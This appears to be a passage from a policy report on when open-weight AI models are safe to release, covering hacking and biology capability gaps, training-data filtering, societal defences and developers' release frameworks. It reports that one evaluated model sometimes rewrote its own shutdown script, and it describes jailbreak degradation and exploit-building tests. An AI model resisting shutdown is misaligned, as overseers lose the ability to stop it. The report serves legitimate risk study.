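To match closed models across a whole risk area, an open-weight model must get similar results on many kinds of task. By that standard, GLM-5.2 was level with closed models from November 2025 to February 2026, depending on the test, and Kimi K3 was somewhat further along. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, supports this ordering. Irregular found that Kimi K3 could keep a long attack going through repeated setbacks in a set of challenges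 where GLM-5.2 had solved none. On a harder set called FrontierCyber, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified solutions.

Parity in real attacks would be even harder to establish, because The Last Ones has no active defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route its designers deliberately built in. The two institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone has given it initial access.

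An open-weight model can be dangerous without matching the best closed one. The low-skilled attacker in the OALABS logs used older hosted models to break into companies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, describes an October 2026 experiment on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed a single click from the victim. The fixes reveal where the flaws are, so the experiment isn't evidence that GLM-5.3 could have found them itself. But an attacker could still use this method against any copy of Firefox that hasn't yet been updated.

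### Models trained on less cyber data

Moonshot was one of two Chinese developers that responded to fears about hacking by limiting what their next models learned. It removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 24 October 2026, while keeping general coding skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures.

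This is a better comparison than one between two companies' models, which differ in many other ways. The filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor. The measures therefore slowed the growth of its hacking ability without reversing it, and people who download the weights can try to train the missing skills back in. Because the test is Moonshot's own, the score cannot be compared with other models' ExploitBench results.

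Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, released the AI model Hy4 on 4 November. Reuters reported in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) that the company limited the model's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content. Tencent (2026) promised to release the weights within days of the announcement, along with system cards, which describe a model's abilities and tests.

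Limiting the data does not prove that Hy4 is worse at hacking than its peers. That would require scores for Hy4 and models such as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 on the same test. The limits may have had little effect, because much of hacking is general programming and defensive material also explains how attacks work. OpenAI's cuts to the biology data for gpt-oss made little apparent difference to that model's ability.

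### Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek

DeepSeek paid for the broadest outside evaluation of a recent open-weight model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers an updated version of the V4 Pro model that CAISI had tested in April. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. The two companies agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not change the findings. The assessment compares the updated model with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

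| Area | Main result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests, and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a good deal, but trails the strongest models on advanced reasoning and hazardous compounds |
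| Manipulation | Makes covert attempts that are easier to spot than its predecessor's; avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but less often than other models |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long |

Concordia found that DeepSeek's newest model had weaker dangerous abilities in all five areas than the best closed and the best open-weight models. Other open-weight models had therefore come closer to a danger level, and by a marginal-risk standard DeepSeek's model added little risk.

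The model's abilities were modest, but its safeguards were weak. When testers kept adapting their jailbreaks, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Turning on the provider's external filters raised its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With the filters on, it was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models, but without them it broke safety rules much more often.

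Concordia found that the model sometimes rewrote its own shutdown script, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. It may have behaved differently than it would in real use, and nobody knows whether that made it more or less likely to rewrite the script.

Concordia tested the model through an API and did not retrain it, so even the results without filters do not show the worst case. Its finding that the model cannot complete an attack on a live target applies only to the model as DeepSeek built it.

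### The gap in each area

General ability is the easiest to compare. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. The difference in score was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of around three months, so by this measure the gap was not closing.

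A model can also be further behind the best closed models in a dangerous skill than in general ability. GLM-5.3 had caught up with closed flagship models on one general index, but its score on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests only matched what the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. A developer that used the general index to estimate GLM-5.3's hacking ability would have overestimated it.

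Biology has fewer tests, and most are less direct. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that in OpenAI's 2025 test of tacit knowledge, the best models, open and closed, came within five percentage points of the estimated level of human experts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks.

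GPT-5.5 came out nine months after OpenAI first treated a product as "High" in biology. If "a few months" means fewer than nine, GLM-5.2 is already more capable in biology than the systems that prompted the 2025 warnings. This is an inference from test scores, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit from 2025 models. CAISI's biology test cannot confirm or rule out the inference, because it measured how readily and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions, not whether the answers were correct.

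| Area | Latest estimate of the gap | Date of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 4 months on average | May 2026 |
| Hacking | 6 to 7 months, for GLM-5.3 | October 2026 |
| Biology | "A few months", for GLM-5.2 | Mid-2026 |
| Chemistry, manipulation, loss of control | No figure in months; DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 is behind the best closed and open-weight models | November 2026 |

The hacking estimate of six to seven months, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, suggests that open-weight models would reach the next danger level around October or November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4 came out. The limits on their training data may have kept both below that level, but the government institutes' published comparisons predate both models.

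## When do society's defences make release acceptable?

Defenders can use the months before open-weight models catch up with a closed model to fix the flaws that either could be used to exploit. Better defences reduce the harm a given model can do, so a developer can raise its capability threshold for withholding weights as defences improve, and should lower it if they weaken.

### The adaptation period

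*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability without changing what models can do or who has them. It distinguishes three kinds of measure: avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when one succeeds. Against AI-written phishing emails, a company could hide its staff's contact details (avoidance), train staff to spot fake messages (defence), and keep false documents on its servers to mislead thieves (remedy).

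Society's defences act on successive steps of an attack, so their effects multiply. Suppose publishing a model would lead to 1,000 attacks a year, of which 20 percent would succeed and cost $1 million each. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If society halves the number of attacks, the success rate and the cost of each success, the loss falls to $25 million. A developer that accepts an expected loss of at most $50 million a year could then publish a model it would otherwise have withheld.

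In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why society has limited time to prepare its defences. Training the best model costs more every year, but the cost of reproducing an ability falls quickly. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that tried to permanently stop a dangerous ability from spreading would have to monitor more and more people, with declining success. Toner would instead use the time before the ability becomes widely available, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it. Society can lengthen this buffer by delaying wide availability, or by forecasting the ability sooner so that defenders can start earlier.

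When deciding whether to release a model, Thinking Machines Lab asks whether the "ecosystem" is ready as well as whether the model is safe. It wants several layers of defence, including organisations that patch early or catch attacks in progress, and research into tools that use AI to strengthen defences on a large scale. Whether these layers can be ready in time depends on the danger, and computer security is the easier case.

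### Software: from finding a flaw to installing the repair

To fix a software flaw, someone has to find it, the software's maker has to write a patch, and every user has to install it. AI has made the first step much faster. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software early access to Mythos Preview. At the launch, Anthropic reported that the model had already found flaws in every major operating system and browser, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

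Patching is slower, especially for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably excludes flaws not yet patched. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws of all severities. It had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers, who had patched 629, or 12 percent of those reported. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7 patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

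*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is more critical. It calculates a fix rate of 0.6 percent, because Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 flaws as fixed out of 37,966 candidates. But maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, so 12 percent is the fairer figure. The ledger also omits any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). VulnCheck does have other evidence that the reports waste some of the maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

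A patch protects only the people who install it. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's annual study fully fixed 26 percent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which analyses data that the security company Qualys supplied for the study, found that 35 percent of affected instances were still open four weeks after CISA listed a flaw. About 9 percent, or 47 million, had no prospect of repair in the near term. Organisations had fixed more instances than in any earlier year, but the number of instances had grown faster. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so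 the backlog may have grown since.

Attackers have also become faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's figures for the average time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw. That time fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, meaning the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch. Patching can still limit the number of later victims, but it can also help attackers. GLM-5.3 used Firefox's published fixes to build working attacks.

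In June 2026 CISA gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most serious flaws (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). In October it set them a Thursday deadline to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a worldwide repair effort, but CISA's deadline did not bind private hospitals or foreign governments.

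Seven months of early access was enough time to find many flaws, but not to fix most of those reported to open-source projects, let alone install the fixes. On this evidence, defenders were not ready by early November for an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview.

### Biology: why defences take longer

For biology, Toner suggests DNA order screening, better outbreak detection, vaccines, treatments, and stocks of protective equipment. She is not a biosecurity expert and offers the list as a sketch, but it covers the main stages at which society could stop an attack.

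The first defence is screening orders for custom DNA. Laboratories buy this DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. An attacker can avoid these checks by finding one supplier that does not do them, even if suppliers with 95 percent of the market do.

Detection helps against an outbreak only by letting everyone respond earlier. If infections double every three days, finding the outbreak 12 days sooner means the response begins with one-sixteenth as many cases. Protective equipment is useful at that point because a good mask works against an airborne pathogen that nobody has identified yet. Somebody has to buy the masks beforehand, though, and replace them when they expire.

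Vaccines take longer to develop and distribute than software patches. A software company can send a patch to a million computers at almost no cost, while a vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and given to people one at a time. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Western regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, which was exceptionally fast. Toner favours vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, since society could develop these before an attack.

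AI may speed up some of this research, but it does less to shorten trials and manufacturing. A model that finds a software flaw can often help write the patch, whereas a model that helps someone make a pathogen does not give doctors a finished treatment.

The adaptation period for AI that can help novices create known biological threats may already be over. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of providing meaningful help of this kind, which Toner took as a sign that the period had begun. If GLM-5.2 had passed the same level by June 2026, as its test scores suggest, the period lasted less than a year and a half.

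### Conditions that someone could check

"Society is ready" is too vague a condition for deciding whether to release a model's weights. A developer could use measurable conditions instead, but an obvious one, the share of known flaws that software makers have patched, can mislead. Suppose defenders with early access to a model find 80 serious flaws in a program and patch 60. An attacker who later downloads the model can find the same 80, and the 20 unpatched ones still work on every computer that runs the program. If any one of them is enough to break in, every user is still exposed to that attacker, even though three-quarters of the known flaws have been patched.

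A more useful test would set the release candidate against fully updated software and see whether it can still get in. The levels below are illustrative:

| Condition for release | Who could measure it | What existed in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In a month of searching, the model finds no new way to take over the latest versions of the main browsers and operating systems | Software makers with early access, or government testers | Glasswing partners search their own products, but do not publish most of what they find |
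| 95 percent of hospitals, power companies and other essential services install critical patches within a week | National cybersecurity agencies | Verizon and Qualys publish patching rates for the organisations in their data |
| Defenders detect 90 percent of simulated attacks that use the model | UK AISI or CAISI | UK AISI measures attacks on test networks, mostly without active defenders |
| 99 percent of DNA orders go through screening, and suppliers refuse disguised test orders for dangerous sequences | Governments, by placing the test orders | Apparently no regular worldwide measurement |
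| Essential workers have enough protective equipment for 90 days | Health ministries, by auditing stocks | Apparently no common international measurement |

A developer would need to wait only for the conditions that match its model's dangers. If the model is strong in hacking but weak in biology, the developer could publish it once the first three conditions were met, without waiting for DNA suppliers. The developer should also leave a safety margin, because stocks expire and programmers introduce new flaws after the weights are out.

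No single body appears to assess readiness across all these areas. The US government's Gold Eagle programme, which coordinates work on software flaws, might eventually assess some of them. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, found that experts considered the government's promises overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. To assess readiness, the programme would also need data on whether patches have been installed, which software makers may not have.

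### Releasing to defenders first

Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, to give society more time to adapt. Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic expanded it in June, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). The company said it would make models of this class generally available once it had much stronger safeguards. Releasing the weights openly would be a further stage, without those safeguards.

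At each stage, more defenders learn what the model can do, but attackers also get more chances to gain access to it. If every organisation with access has a 0.1 percent chance of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one failure is about 5 percent with 50 organisations and 63 percent with 1,000. Such a failure still does less damage than publishing the weights, because the developer can close the attacker's account.

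Widening access to a powerful model brings less additional benefit as more organisations join. The makers of an operating system can protect a billion people with one patch, while the thousandth company to join mostly protects itself. Most organisations also don't need a powerful model to install patches that others have written, but they lack staff and time when they can take their systems offline. This is a strong reason to begin with the makers of widely used software, then spend money on repairs before widening access much further. Otherwise, more organisations will send more vulnerability reports to the same overworked maintainers.

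But a small group cannot keep its discoveries to itself for long. VulnCheck found that the number of flaws marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. It attributes such duplicates to other people finding and fixing the same flaws first. If that is right, attackers with comparable tools could find the flaws too.

### If the defences are never ready

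A developer that wants to keep its weights private for commercial reasons could always justify doing so by pointing to another unprotected hospital. Some conditions would also delay release for ever even if the developer acted in good faith. If 9 percent of known security holes have no prospect of repair, a rule that requires every system to be patched would be a permanent ban. A rule based on the total backlog of unrepaired holes has a similar problem, because the backlog can grow even when defenders are working faster than ever. Setting the required level of defence in advance, at one that some organisations already reach, would make the condition harder to abuse.

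The people who must meet the conditions may also have no stake in the release. A water company gains little from open weights and will not patch its systems faster to obtain them. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after it understood them. Governments can set deadlines, as CISA did, or pay for repairs, but progress may be slow if a developer only waits for others to act.

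In some areas, defences may never catch up. Toner warns that AI progress could leave too little time to adapt, or that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. She expects adaptation to work less well against AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience with that problem. Where defences stay weak, the conditions for release are not met and the developer should keep withholding the weights, although Toner's point about falling costs means that withholding only delays the risk.

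Using the law to stop an ability from spreading also takes great effort. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable partly because weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI has no bottleneck that is as easy to control. Synthetic DNA may be a partial bottleneck for biological weapons, so screening orders for it is worth improving even if vaccines remain slow to arrive.

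### Open weights as a defence

Some people think that withholding weights weakens defenders. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers, and that open models allow many teams to find and repair flaws. NVIDIA has a commercial interest because it sells the chips that run these models, but Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 shows that at least some defenders have this need.

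Whether equal access to a model helps defenders more than attackers changes over time. Giving both sides a new model on the same day favours attackers at first, because they can use a flaw at once, while defenders have to write, test and distribute a patch. Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more later, as developers use such models to catch flaws before they ship their software. Bernardi and colleagues likewise think that defenders could gain the advantage if the best models repaired flaws faster than widely available ones could exploit them. That requires defenders to have the better models first, which open release on the first day prevents.

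Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a different reason not to restrict weights in advance. It argues that people should press for pre-emptive action only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late, and that criminal hacking does not meet this test. This is plausible for many kinds of hacking, because a wave of break-ins would push organisations to patch and governments could still restrict later models. But the model used in the break-ins would remain public, and the 9 percent of holes that nobody will patch soon would remain open. The argument is much weaker for biology, where the first warning could be a pandemic.

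## Where have developers and researchers drawn the line?

Developers that publish their best models mostly compare each new model with those already available. American companies that keep their best models closed mostly describe a dangerous ability and promise to act when a model develops it. DeepSeek combines both methods in the policy it published on 3 December 2026, which according to ChinaTechNews is China's first frontier risk policy written specifically for open weights.

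### DeepSeek's three levels

The policy is a 12-page summary of DeepSeek's internal rules. The company approves hosting and publication separately. It also rates each model separately in four risk areas, because a model with unremarkable overall scores can still lead in one dangerous subject. In each area, it compares the model with both the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading closed models.

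| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Complete the standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Compare the risk with red lines, apply safeguards, test without server-side filters, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
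| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Get the committee's approval and document a safety margin between the residual risk and the red line |

The imaginary model from the first section completes 60 of 100 simulated break-ins, while the best open-weight model completes 55 and the best closed one 80. DeepSeek would rate this model L2 for cyberattacks. If it knew less biology than existing open-weight models, it would be L1 for biology. DeepSeek would still need the committee's approval, because it cannot publish the weights for one subject and withhold them for another.

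DeepSeek takes its red-line categories from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. An earlier version of that framework defined red lines as intolerable thresholds and added lower "yellow lines" as early warnings. DeepSeek uses expert judgement rather than fixed numbers to decide how close a model is to a red line. Its evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that form of release reduce the risk enough.

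According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the evaluators must then record the severity and likelihood of each harm, the uncertainty, and both the marginal and the cumulative contribution to risk. Recording the cumulative contribution partly answers the objection that small increases in risk add up, though DeepSeek sets no numerical limit on the total.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and 刘 report that DeepSeek must test every open-weight candidate without its server-side filters, while 程 lists this among the conditions for L2. None mentions fine-tuning the model before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A model could therefore pass because it refuses dangerous requests, then lose those refusals after a few minutes of fine-tuning once it is released.

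The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global. The teams that evaluate models must be independent of the teams that release them. But the committee is internal, and some of its members work on the products whose release it has to approve.

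If DeepSeek finds the residual risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 魏 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线*. When it publishes a model, the model card must name the risk areas covered, summarise the test results and give the reasons for release. DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin, so outsiders may learn that an L3 model had a margin but not how wide it was.

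A larger weakness is that L1 does not require a red-line analysis. Suppose the red line were at 70 simulated break-ins and another developer published a model that completed 90. If DeepSeek's next model completed 75, it would cross the red line but still count as L1, because it would be weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek could still stop the release under its general rule against unacceptable residual risk, but the L1 procedure would not prompt it to check. This could matter soon, because Concordia AI found DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 weaker than the best open-weight models in every area it tested. On ability alone, the model would probably be L1 in all of those areas.

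Tse and colleagues avoid this problem in their November 2026 framework by applying the red lines regardless of how a model compares with others. DeepSeek could adopt the same rule by requiring at least a brief red-line analysis at L1.

### Removing dangerous training data

Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reports. This limit is looser than DeepSeek's and covers only cyber capability. If the best closed model completed 80 break-ins, Moonshot could publish a model that completed 79 and stay within that aim, while DeepSeek would first have to do a red-line analysis.

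According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot says that closed models that have been public for at least three months are still ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This statement describes one model and does not commit Moonshot to a three-month delay for the next one.

The model's hacking ability had risen steadily as Moonshot expanded the later phases of training. Moonshot traced the ability to security material mixed into the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and the training rewards success. The company therefore removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

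This filtering cut the model's score from 90.5 to 81 percent on an internal test that used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

Reuters reports that Tencent sought to keep Hy4's cybersecurity training "defensive" by removing material on subjects such as exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions) and penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses). But defenders use these skills too. Analysts reverse-engineer malware to learn what it does, and companies hire penetration testers to find holes before criminals do. A hospital's security staff might therefore find the filtered model less useful. Moonshot argues that open-weight models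 help organisations inspect old software that gets little attention, but its published comparison measures only the model's ability to attack, so it doesn't show how much help defenders lost.

Removing training data is a precaution, and it becomes a condition of release only if the developer states in advance what score the filtered model must stay below, then checks how easily an attacker could restore the missing skill. Moonshot published a score but no limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have withheld the unfiltered model. DeepSeek comes closer to setting a condition because it lists removing an ability among its responses to an unacceptable risk.

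This method may work better for biology than for hacking, because few customers need detailed virology, while almost all want a model that can program. But OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that halving the biology data is not enough, and a developer would probably have to remove much more.

### American and European developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. Most of the versions it covers date from 2025. The common elements include capability thresholds and measures to keep unauthorised people from obtaining the weights. A policy that requires such measures for a dangerous model therefore rules out open release, even if it never mentions open weights.

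Meta's July 2025 framework covers release directly. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta keeps it inside the company until it has reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable the attack, Meta stops development. OpenAI's April 2025 policy instead requires safeguards once a model reaches "High" capability. Many of those safeguards work only on a hosted model, so "High" is in practice close to a limit for open weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss only after concluding that even a fine-tuned version stayed below "High".

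METR's list does not include Mistral or any Chinese developer, but Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) explains that signatories must set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, and its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) says they must base release decisions on whether the risk is acceptable. In November 2025, the institute compared eight companies and named a safety framework for all except Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. DeepSeek and Z.ai have since helped write one.

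| Developer | Form of the line | Risk areas | Consequence | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (December 2026) | Comparison with open and closed models, plus red lines | Cyber, chemical and biological, manipulation, loss of control | More tests at L2; no open weights at L3 without a safety margin | Internal ethics committee, at L2 and L3 |
| Moonshot (October 2026) | No advance on the best existing cyber ability | Cyber | Company aims not to publish the weights | Not reported |
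| Tencent (November 2026) | No level reported | Cyber, with a general commitment on biology | Filters the training data | Not reported |
| Meta (July 2025) | Help with a catastrophic attack | Cyber, chemical and biological | No release, or an end to development | Senior managers |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" ability | Chemical and biological, cyber, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
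| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research, loss of control | Stronger protection of the weights and a safety review before deployment | Internal governance bodies |
| Nvidia (2025) | Risk score based on capability, use and autonomy | Cyber, weapons, manipulation, discrimination | Closer review as the score rises | More senior reviewers for riskier models |
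| Mistral (EU code, 2025) | Thresholds that the company must set itself | Systemic risks under the code | No release if the company finds the risk unacceptable | The company |
| Alibaba (November 2025) | No framework listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |

These entries describe companies' written policies, which often commit them to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve such policies against established risk management practices. The median score was about 18 percent, and a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54 percent.

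### Anthropic's statement and the industry letter

In July 2026 Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost, and reports suggested that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, responded with an open letter opposing government restrictions on open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) identifies Anthropic as the most prominent company that did not sign.

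The 24 July letter from NVIDIA and the others compares open weights to open-source software, which runs most of the internet and which the US military also uses. The comparison works for the economic benefits but less well for safety, because open-source maintainers can issue a patch that users want to install, while someone misusing a model has no reason to install a safer version.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied in a statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. His larger worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States, a danger he thinks does not depend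 on whether they publish the weights. To address it, he would restrict chip sales and stop large-scale distillation of American models.

To address misuse, Amodei proposes mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, since that is in its interest too.

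Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and can strengthen competition. He rejects their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears attackers would benefit more, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while building defences would take years. He wants tests to settle such questions, and mentions modular training, which Anthropic and AE Studio have researched, as one possible way to make open-weight models safer.

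In the proposal, Amodei does not specify what test result should block a release, or whether an open-weight model should face a stricter limit than a hosted one. Supporters of mandatory testing could therefore still disagree about whether a given model should be released.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers benefit when open-weight models face more scrutiny. It also reports that David Sacks and other critics think this could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep competitors out. The article grouped OpenAI with Anthropic, but OpenAI signed the industry letter that appeared two days later. A company can consistently want dangerous models tested and oppose restrictions on open-weight models as a whole.

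### What researchers propose

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes several tiers of release instead of a single choice between publishing and withholding. A developer would assess a model's risks and widen access only as far as it could demonstrate safety, rather than let commercial pressure or a general belief in openness decide. DeepSeek's levels also set stricter conditions for more capable models. But DeepSeek sorts models by comparing them with others, so a model can move to a lower level without becoming safer when a competitor publishes a stronger one.

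Tse and colleagues are stricter than DeepSeek. They recommend third-party audits for the most capable open-weight models, while DeepSeek leaves the decision to its own committee. They also want a wider safety margin for open weights. DeepSeek requires a margin at L3 but sets no minimum width. Concordia AI co-wrote both Tse and colleagues' framework and the one from which DeepSeek draws its red lines, which partly explains the similarities between the two documents. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if two groups had reached the same design independently.

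Academic defenders of openness have focused on what counts as evidence of danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors proposed the six-step analysis of marginal risk. They count some benefits of openness that a safety test cannot measure, such as letting more people decide what behaviour is acceptable in a model and reducing society's dependence on a few systems with the same flaws. They do not argue that developers should publish every model. Their method could support withholding one if the added risk were large and hard to defend against, but they do not specify how large the risk would have to be.

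Greenblatt draws the line differently from any of the companies, at models that can greatly speed up AI research or survive without human help. OpenAI and Google also track the ability to speed up AI research, but they restrict models that give substantial help with biological weapons as well. A developer following their policies would withhold some models whose release Greenblatt would hesitate to oppose.

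### Disagreements and common ground

Hardly anyone quoted here wants all models to be open or all to be closed, although people on both sides often describe the dispute as one between open and closed AI. Anthropic opposes a ban on open weights. DeepSeek, which has built its reputation on publishing weights, accepts that it should withhold some models. Meta, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all signed the letter defending open weights, and all have safety policies that restrict dangerous models or require closer review of them. Both camps accept that weak models should remain free to download.

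DeepSeek, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, which released Inkling, also agree that a developer should test an open-weight model without the protections a host would provide. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab went further and fine-tuned their models for harm as part of their testing. A shared minimum standard for such tests would be a realistic next step, because no one would first have to agree on how much danger is acceptable.

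The developers disagree more seriously about whether the line should move. Moonshot's limit and the boundaries between DeepSeek's levels rise as the best models improve. Meta, OpenAI and Google mostly define dangerous abilities without reference to competitors. The difference will matter most when a reckless developer publishes a model that others would have withheld. Under Moonshot's rule, that release allows everyone else to publish something as capable. A fixed level would still block them, even though withholding their own models would protect people less than before.

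Developers also cover different dangers. Moonshot's promise covers only hacking. DeepSeek and Google include manipulation, which OpenAI stopped tracking under its policy in April 2025. A model that was unusually good at persuading people could therefore need special approval at DeepSeek but not under OpenAI's policy, even if both companies agreed about its abilities.

Whether open weights favour defenders is partly a factual question, and the answer may differ between areas. The industry letter's signatories have their best evidence in software, where Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself, while Amodei's best evidence is in biology, where vaccines take far longer than software patches. A policy could accept both by allowing open weights to be more capable in software than in biology, and DeepSeek's separate ratings already make that possible.

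## How do governments monitor open weights, and when would they restrict them?

The United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom all monitor open-weight models in some way, and three of them have legal powers they could use against a release. None has announced a capability threshold at which it would stop a developer from publishing weights. A government could make such a threshold binding on companies, which can change their own release policies at any time.

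### The American plan of 2024

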